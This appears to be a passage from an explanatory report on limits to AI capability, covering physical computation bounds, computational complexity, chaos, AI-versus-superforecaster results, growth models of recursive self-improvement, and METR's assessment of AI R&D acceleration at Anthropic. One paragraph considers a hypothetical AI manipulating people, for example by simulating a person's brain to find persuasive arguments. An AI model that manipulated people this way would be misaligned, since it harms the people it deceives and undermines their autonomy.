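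Reaching Landauer's limit would take a new kind of chip, since Epoch AI estimates that present chip technology can improve only about 200-fold in energy efficiency. But the limit applies only to operations that lose information. A *reversible* computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so it would have nothing to erase and could in principle use even less energy.

This limit is far above the human level. At 3e19 FLOP per joule, the brain's 20 watts would support 6e20 FLOP/s, about 600,000 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain. If Cannell is right that reliable signals need much more energy than the minimum, the real margin is smaller, but a data centre can use far more than 20 watts.

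Biological brains may be much closer to a limit of their own. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, using protein valves that sometimes open by accident. A thin axon has few valves, so one opening by accident can set off a false signal. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin explains that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and that many in the brain are already close to that. Thicker axons help little, because doubling the width doubles the energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster. So evolution probably couldn't make people much more intelligent just by adding neurons or speeding them up. Chips have noise problems too, but engineers can switch to a different material or start again with a new design.

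Chips are also much faster than neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times. If imitating one spike took 1,000 switches in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This estimate considers only switching speed, and real AI systems also spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

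### How much room is left

Landauer's limit applies to each joule, so more energy allows more computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by another factor of 3,000. Multiplying the two gives 300,000. Their full estimates, in effective compute, are:

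| Source of growth | Room left | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 OOMs | Comparison with a human upbringing, plus improvements on the brain |
| Chip technology | about 6 OOMs | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 OOMs | A larger share of electricity, and more solar power |
| Chip production in space | a further 9 OOMs | Capturing all the energy the sun emits |

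The total is 24 OOMs on Earth and 33 with all of the sun's energy. The software figure is both the largest and the least certain. It goes like this:

1. A person's learning up to adulthood takes about 1e24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6 will take about 1e29 FLOP to train, if the step up from GPT-4 is as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If GPT-6 gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, its training is 5 OOMs less efficient than a person's.
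4. Better data and algorithms could improve on the brain by another 4 to 12 OOMs. People spend little of their lives on focused study, their brains are undertrained for their size, and evolution searched blindly.
5. The total is 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13.

The fourth step is the weakest. It supplies 8 of the 13 OOMs, but it rests on an estimate Davidson had not yet published, and its range spans a factor of 100 million. Nobody has built a general learner that beats the brain by even 4 OOMs.

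The guess about GPT-6 matters less. If a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5e26 FLOP, were enough for a model as capable as the one they imagined, the gap in step 3 would shrink to 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint would fall from 13 to about 11.

Even a much lower figure would leave a lot of room for improvement. At the nearly threefold yearly gain Ho and colleagues found for language models, 13 OOMs would take about 27 years and 5 OOMs about ten, though AI that speeds up research could shorten those times considerably.

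### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that a huge amount of extra compute hardly helps. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip has 181,440 routes to choose from with 10 cities and about 6e16 with 20. Computer scientists have proved that this problem is *NP-hard*, which means a fast exact method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. They have long believed that no such method exists. If the best possible method takes 2^n steps for n cities, a computer a million times as fast could handle only 20 more cities in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

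Naam and others have used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI can't run far ahead of people. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can make progress on them need never fear running out of work. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the argument in steps before attacking it:

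1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than everyone else.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even very intelligent AI will have only small effects.

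Gwern thinks each of the first five steps is doubtful or false. The proofs behind step 1 are about exact answers in the worst case, but a delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route. By 2007 a program had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible length.

Step 3 doesn't account for speed. Complexity theory describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, but not how long each step takes. Two players can face the same growth, and one can still be much stronger than the other. Chess and Go are hard in the way Myhrvold describes, but programs beat every human at both.

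As for steps 4 and 5, small advantages add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The difference implies that Komodo would score about 94% in single games against Carlsen and, ignoring draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Naam also argued that an AI might not be able to design its own successor. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as them, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be right as stated, because the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam has a better point if he means that each improvement takes more work than the last. Gwern answers that the AI can also get more compute, and whether its compute grows faster than the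 work required depends on the diminishing returns to research.

Gwern's replies count against a ceiling near the human level, but they don't establish how much better than people AI can get. Approximation also fails for some problems, such as finding an encryption key, where a nearly correct answer is useless. A 256-bit key has about 1e77 possible values. If testing each one took only the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit, testing them all would take about 4e56 joules, which the sun would need 3e22 years to produce. No intelligence could find such a key by brute force, but it might find a flaw in the cipher or avoid the problem altogether. Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has stolen keys and intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them.

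The *no-free-lunch theorems* are another supposed barrier. In the best-known version, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had proved something similar for learning. Suppose we turn over the first nine cards in a row of ten, and all are red. If every possible row of red and black cards is equally likely, we can learn nothing about the tenth card from the first nine, and no guesser can expect to be right more than half the time.

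People can learn anything at all because some patterns are much more common than others in the real world. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. They rule out a learner that is best at everything conceivable, but they give no reason to think that people have already found most of the real world's patterns.

### When small errors grow

Chaos limits prediction even for someone with unlimited compute and perfect knowledge of the laws of nature. In a *chaotic* system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e and becomes useless at an error U will last

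T = d × log₂(U/e) days.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days. If today's temperature readings are off by 1 degree and a forecast is useless once it is off by 8, the error has to double three times, so the forecast lasts 15 days. With readings accurate to half a degree it would last 20 days, and with readings accurate to a quarter of a degree, 25. Each extra five days requires measurements twice as precise, so an extra 50 days would require measurements 1,024 times as precise.

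AI Impacts has studied what this means for very intelligent AI. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round pins, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. Because the pins are curved, a small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it bounces off, and by the next pin the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the width of an atom, 1e-10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next pin.

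A camera that measured the ball's position to a hundredth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about five bounces. Making it 100,000 times more precise, to the width of an atom, would add only seven more. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits the forecast, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude from examples like this that some abilities have a provable ceiling, however intelligent the agent is. They accept that some features of chaotic systems can often still be predicted. For example, anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day next July.

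How far the ceiling is above the human level depends on the task. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI can do better. They turned out to be far from perfect at chess. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so an AI would have to win through faster reactions or by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table, as professional players already do.

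The same page applies this to manipulating people. In one imagined method, an AI simulates somebody's brain, tries thousands of arguments on the simulation and uses the one that works. But neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, so the simulation would soon stop matching the person. This is a good reason to doubt that method, but human fraudsters do quite well without simulating anybody, and an AI could learn from far more conversations than any fraudster has had.

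Critics accept the mathematics but not the idea that it protects people from a more intelligent AI. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument would prove too much, since people also live in a chaotic world and still carry out plans. Showing that AI can't do much better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. An agent can also control what it can't predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking it rapidly enough makes it stand upright. A comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that having more control over an outcome reduces the need for an accurate long-range forecast.

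An agent that can keep measuring and correcting needs to predict only a short way ahead. It could also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, and a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests using a very capable AI this way. Chaos is a serious obstacle mainly when a plan needs a long chain of precise events and allows no corrections along the way.

Even for the weather, nobody is sure exactly where the limit lies. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for dates in 2020. The resulting forecasts were useful for 27.5 days on average and still beat the ordinary ones after 33 days. But the search used the weather that followed, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The corrected starting conditions helped another model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing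 its error by at most 21%, so many of the corrections must have made up for GraphCast's own faults.

AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors grow much more slowly in these models than in the physical equations. They trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast movements of the air. Tiny errors did grow quickly in the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps. The models apparently do well because they learn how small movements affect large ones without following each small movement.

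Weather forecasting also shows that an estimated limit can apply to only one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 1e30 years of records. That estimate was for one way of using the data. Today's models use the data differently, learn from about 40 years of it, and outperform the best physics-based forecasts on many measures.

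### What extra intelligence can buy

Even a perfect prediction is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of an infinitely intelligent baseball player, who would still miss some balls because his arms can move only so fast. Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply the same idea to the whole economy. Most things people want take both thinking and physical work, and AI is making thinking cheaper much faster than physical work is speeding up.

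Suppose developing a new drug takes 50 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of laboratory work. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 weeks to 55. Even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce it to 50, so the first tenfold speedup provides nearly all the benefit.

This assumes that better thinking doesn't reduce the laboratory work, which it often would. A chemist who makes better guesses can test 10 compounds instead of 100. One of Kording's readers raised a related objection: if poor software is what mainly holds robots back, more intelligent AI would speed up physical work too. Kording is surely right that thinking alone can't build a house, but his argument doesn't show how many houses people could build with the same bricks if they thought better. In his model, the answer depends on how easily people can replace physical goods and in-person services with virtual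 ones, which he says economists could and should measure.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts describes their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks the data may show only that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. It also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a far more intelligent machine, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

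In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the boldest claim about a ceiling near the human level. They think that in many fields most of the remaining error comes from chance, and that people can already do nearly as well as is possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

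### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of this claim because the answers eventually become known. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25.

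ForecastBench, a continuing test, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which used AI results from October 2025, put superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points. The institute expected AI to draw level in November 2026, but in July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI.

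That wording allows for a remaining gap. If a Google DeepMind system on the list were exactly as good as the superforecasters, the superforecasters would still lead by as much as they did about 14% of the time. So the evidence is weak both for a difference and for equality. For Cassi's system, the corresponding figure is 41%.

The human scores are also old. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, complains that the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. The institute accepts that these estimates get less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the criticism is fair. A few months earlier, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), it put the superforecasters' Brier score at about 0.039 on questions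 from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a problem for both sides. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which is already a forecast. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably beat it. Prices might be close to the limit of what anyone can know, or skilled forecasters might have already traded on what they know, in which case prices would improve as the forecasters did.

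AI has also entered open competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Bots took first, second and fifth place when that contest ended on September 5, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

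AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at some harder kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts thought this was true of conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The cup also covers only about four months, and nobody has been able to test competent AI forecasters over several years.

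Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. That has held so far, though AI has roughly matched trained people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it should be fairly clear by mid-2027 whether AI will stop at that level.

Alexander also tries to estimate how much room forecasting has to improve in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, where he considers Daniel Reeves's argument for a low ceiling. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for film revenues, which may mean the simple models were already close to the best anyone could do. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games hard to predict, for instance with salary caps that stop one team from buying all the best players. On Metaculus's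 questions, which are mostly about world politics, professionals beat a naive forecast by about three times as many Brier points as the markets did on football.

Alexander uses a scale on which average people score about 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He estimates the highest score AI could reach by drawing on three analogies. The last column shows the average probability such an AI would assign to an event that the market puts at 50% and that later happens.

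| AI improves on the best people by as much as... | Maximum score | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| top chess programs improved on the best human players | 85 | 62% |

These are rough analogies, and Alexander says he did some of the conversions on a napkin. The chess row is especially doubtful because it compares pawns with forecasting skill. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%. But even his most generous estimate would move a typical 50% forecast to only 62%. An AI could be much better than every human forecaster and still be unsure about most of what people ask it.

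An accuracy advantage of a few points can be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Faster forecasts can also be valuable, even if they are no more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A limit on accuracy therefore doesn't limit how many decisions AI forecasts can improve.

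Persuasion is harder to test than forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that existing experiments ask people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. Persuading people to do that is very different from persuading them to hand over their savings, which researchers can't ethically test. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, disputes both of their predictions, but forecasting results can't settle the prediction about persuasion.

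### Does learning from people stop at the human level?

Language models learn by predicting what people have written. This may seem to prevent them from ever knowing more than people do, because a model that predicted the text perfectly would be imitating its writers perfectly.

Predicting text can take more knowledge than writing it. A chemist can report that a mixture turned blue just by looking at it, but predicting the word "blue" before reading it takes some knowledge of chemistry. A model can also combine facts that no single person knows, since nobody has read more than a tiny share of what people have written.

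Developers can also keep training a model after it has learned to imitate. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to copy moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor AlphaZero needed only the rules of the game, which determined who had won.

In mathematics, a proof checker can serve the same purpose as the rules of a game. The models behind the 2026 results on the Riemann hypothesis, the invariant subspace problem and the Jacobian conjecture first learned from human text, but nobody had written down the answers for them to copy. These results rule out a general cap at existing human knowledge. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that its author, a forecaster, stopped doubting that language models could produce insights close to the frontier of human knowledge once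 they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new knowledge about medicine or society will often require experiments on people, and that societies will rightly refuse to let AI run these without limit. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe. AI can still go beyond human knowledge in such fields, but only as fast as it can gather evidence.

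Forecasting is somewhere between chess and medicine. Outcomes take months to arrive, but a developer can give a bot only the information available on some past date, ask it about events that have since happened and score it immediately. Hindustan Times notes that start-ups repeat this as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a human forecaster, who would remember what happened. The method works less well for questions about policy, because records show what happened after a government raised a tax but not what would have happened if it hadn't.

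## How diminishing returns and ceilings turn into dates

Even if algorithms could improve by something like 13 orders of magnitude, we still don't know when they will have improved by three. The date depends on how much research each improvement takes and how much of that research AI can do. Economists have a standard model for this kind of problem, and small changes in its assumptions can move the date by a decade.

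### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995 to explain why economies need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. A simple version has three steps:

1. Research adds up over time. Call the total so far S.
2. Algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on that total. In suitable units A = S^r, so each time S doubles, A doubles r times.
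3. AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month.

To double A once, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it, but AI now works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so progress is steady. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and this acceleration sustains itself without new chips or extra people. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

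So AI that can do all the research doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion.

The third step makes the strong assumption that nothing else holds the research back, such as a shortage of data, chips for experiments, or human judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. That is slightly faster than the historical trend of a threefold gain each year, or a doubling every seven and a half months.

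| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (3 OOMs) | 43 doublings (13 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.0 | as long as the last | 60 months | 21.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 148 months | about 4,500 years |

If AI took over all AI research in January 2028, algorithms would become about 1,000 times as efficient by early 2031 if r = 1.2, but not until 2040 if r = 0.8. Nobody can currently measure r well enough to tell these values apart.

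The starting speed matters about as much as r. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long. Ten doublings at r = 0.8 would then take about 25 months, less than the 38 months at r = 1.2 with the slower start. So a process that is slowing down can still be very fast for its first few OOMs.

### When a ceiling changes the date

At r = 1.2, doublings shorten so quickly that even an infinite number would take only 55 months in total. Raising the ceiling from 13 orders of magnitude to 26 would add less than two weeks to the time needed to reach it. At r = 0.8 the ceiling hardly matters either, because nobody would get near it for thousands of years.

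A distant ceiling therefore limits how far the process can go, but the date it reaches any level below that ceiling depends on returns and bottlenecks. Algorithms would become 1,000 times as efficient (3 OOMs) on the same date whether the ceiling was at 13 OOMs or 26, but with a ceiling at 2 OOMs they would never become that efficient.

The table assumes that r stays constant up to the ceiling, which is unlikely because each improvement probably gets harder to find as fewer remain. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at 13 OOMs. Ten doublings would then take about 52 months instead of 38. Twenty doublings, or 6 OOMs, would take almost 20 years instead of about four. So a ceiling can slow progress long before anyone reaches it, if it reduces returns along the way.

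Parts of the process can also have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses chips at 50% of their potential, which can become at most twice as good. Gains are also limited when AI speeds up only part of the work, as in Kording's drug example. The result would be a "growth spurt" that looks like self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts.

### Thorstad's objection

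The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect this kind of growth. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion, for example, requires a more intelligent system to be proportionally better at designing its successor. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Good ideas usually get harder to find, and any one slow step can hold up the rest. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement.

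His best-known example of the first point is Moore's law. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth takes more and more research.

But r can stay above 1 even as ideas get harder to find. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. In the Moore's law example, the number of researchers doubled slightly more than four times while transistor density doubled about 20 times, which implies an r of about 5. Progress would have sped up enormously if transistors could have done the research, but the researchers were people, and better chips could not increase their number.

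Thorstad's point about linear improvement is harder to answer. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whether the model is weak or strong. If effective compute kept doubling more quickly, the score would rise faster too, but nobody knows how much another 15 points would matter in ten years. Thorstad is also right about the burden of proof. Past values of r come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and they may not hold for several more orders of magnitude.

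### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers train models to see whether their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while the rest went to experiments. If AI provided a million more researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with a formula that combines labour L and experimental compute E, each set to 1 at the start:

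Research output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. With E fixed at 1, that limit is 2 when ρ is −1, 32 when ρ is −0.2, and 1,024 when ρ is −0.1. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no limit. The dispute is therefore partly about how far below zero ρ is.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. When they counted all research compute equally, labour seemed to replace it easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the leading models, labour and compute had to grow together. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

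People who doubt that compute is a serious bottleneck point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If A doubles, a company can train twice as many models of the same ability on the same chips. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that many new ideas need little compute.

Others reply that some algorithms, such as the transformer, help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't increase capability without more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found mostly this kind of algorithm because they always expected to have more chips the next year. If the supply were fixed, researchers might look for a different kind.

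The objection seems right about the long run, since an experiment can't shrink to nothing. It gives much less reason to doubt the first tenfold or hundredfold improvement, which matters most for dates in the next few years.

### Putting a ceiling into the estimate

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), combined returns, starting speed and a ceiling in one model. It begins when AI can do all AI research and keeps the number of chips fixed. They ran it many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

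| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| How much faster software improves once AI does the research | 2 to 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 OOMs |

They let r fall as software approached its limits. They concluded that AI would probably (about 60%) make more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, but was unlikely (about 20%) to make more than ten years' worth in one year. A year's worth of progress here includes the gains that normally come from buying more chips.

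The ceiling matters much more for the second figure. At recent rates, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so three years of progress is slightly more than 3 OOMs and ten years is about 11. Every ceiling in their range allows 3 OOMs, but those in the lower half rule out 11, however high r is.

The two percentages are careful guesses that depend entirely on the ranges. The range for r extends from values at which the process slows down sharply to values at which it explodes, and only better measurements can narrow it.

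### A threshold of 15% per point

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough. They dropped the assumption that AI does all the research. Instead they multiplied three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. So have the inputs to research, meaning staff and chips for experiments. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r = 1.
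- **How capability responds to efficiency.** The ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, which is about 4.5 points per doubling.
- **How research responds to capability.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its models gain one ECI point. Nobody has measured it directly.

They found that, with r = 1, one extra point has to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. This is the same condition as before in different units, because 4.5 gains of about 15% roughly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

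The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a 9% gain in productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Research also needs chips, so a company whose engineers become four times as productive gets less than four times as much research done. Both of these put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points were probably worth more than the earlier ones.

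A bigger uncertainty is r. The threshold changes a lot if we keep the other numbers and use different estimates of how fast algorithms have improved:

| Algorithmic gain per year | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, which covers all stages of training, would put the threshold below the observed 9%. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If that raised total inputs substantially, r would be lower and the threshold higher.

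So the finding that AI is below the threshold is weak. In a note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have to estimate most of these numbers because AI companies don't publish them. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for a report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and records of how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

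The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR's overall judgement was slightly less precise, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but described that number as very uncertain. Training compute kept growing, but METR was confident that it had not started growing faster, so it was not the reason for the acceleration.

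Much of the evidence came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's report on its model Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. People who saw only public models had less reason to think anything had changed.

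Employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. If the answers were literally true, research effort would have doubled between the two models, which would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about five points ahead.

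Another approach is to count code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

### How far to trust the figure

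METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence nobody else can check the main conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

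Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and rapid progress appeals to investors. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, and its staff seem to have been surprised by what they found. thezvi writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as usual.

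The index mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Either problem would make 1.9 too high. But if AI takes over more of the research, the figure will soon be too low.

Progress has nearly doubled in speed before without any feedback. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and so falls mostly after this change, which means the factor of 1.9 is probably an additional speedup. But the earlier case shows that the cause matters, because a new method can make progress faster without making the next improvement any easier to find.

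METR found no convincing sign that algorithms, data or chips would hold Anthropic back within 12 months. This is the most direct evidence yet against an early compute bottleneck, but it is also some of the least secure, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information.

### Twice as fast without running away

Cunningham and colleagues' result and METR's may seem to conflict, but a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of progress. Let G be the strength of the loop, so that each unit of progress leads to G more units through better AI research. Those lead to G² more, and so on. The total is

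1 + G + G² + G³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − G)

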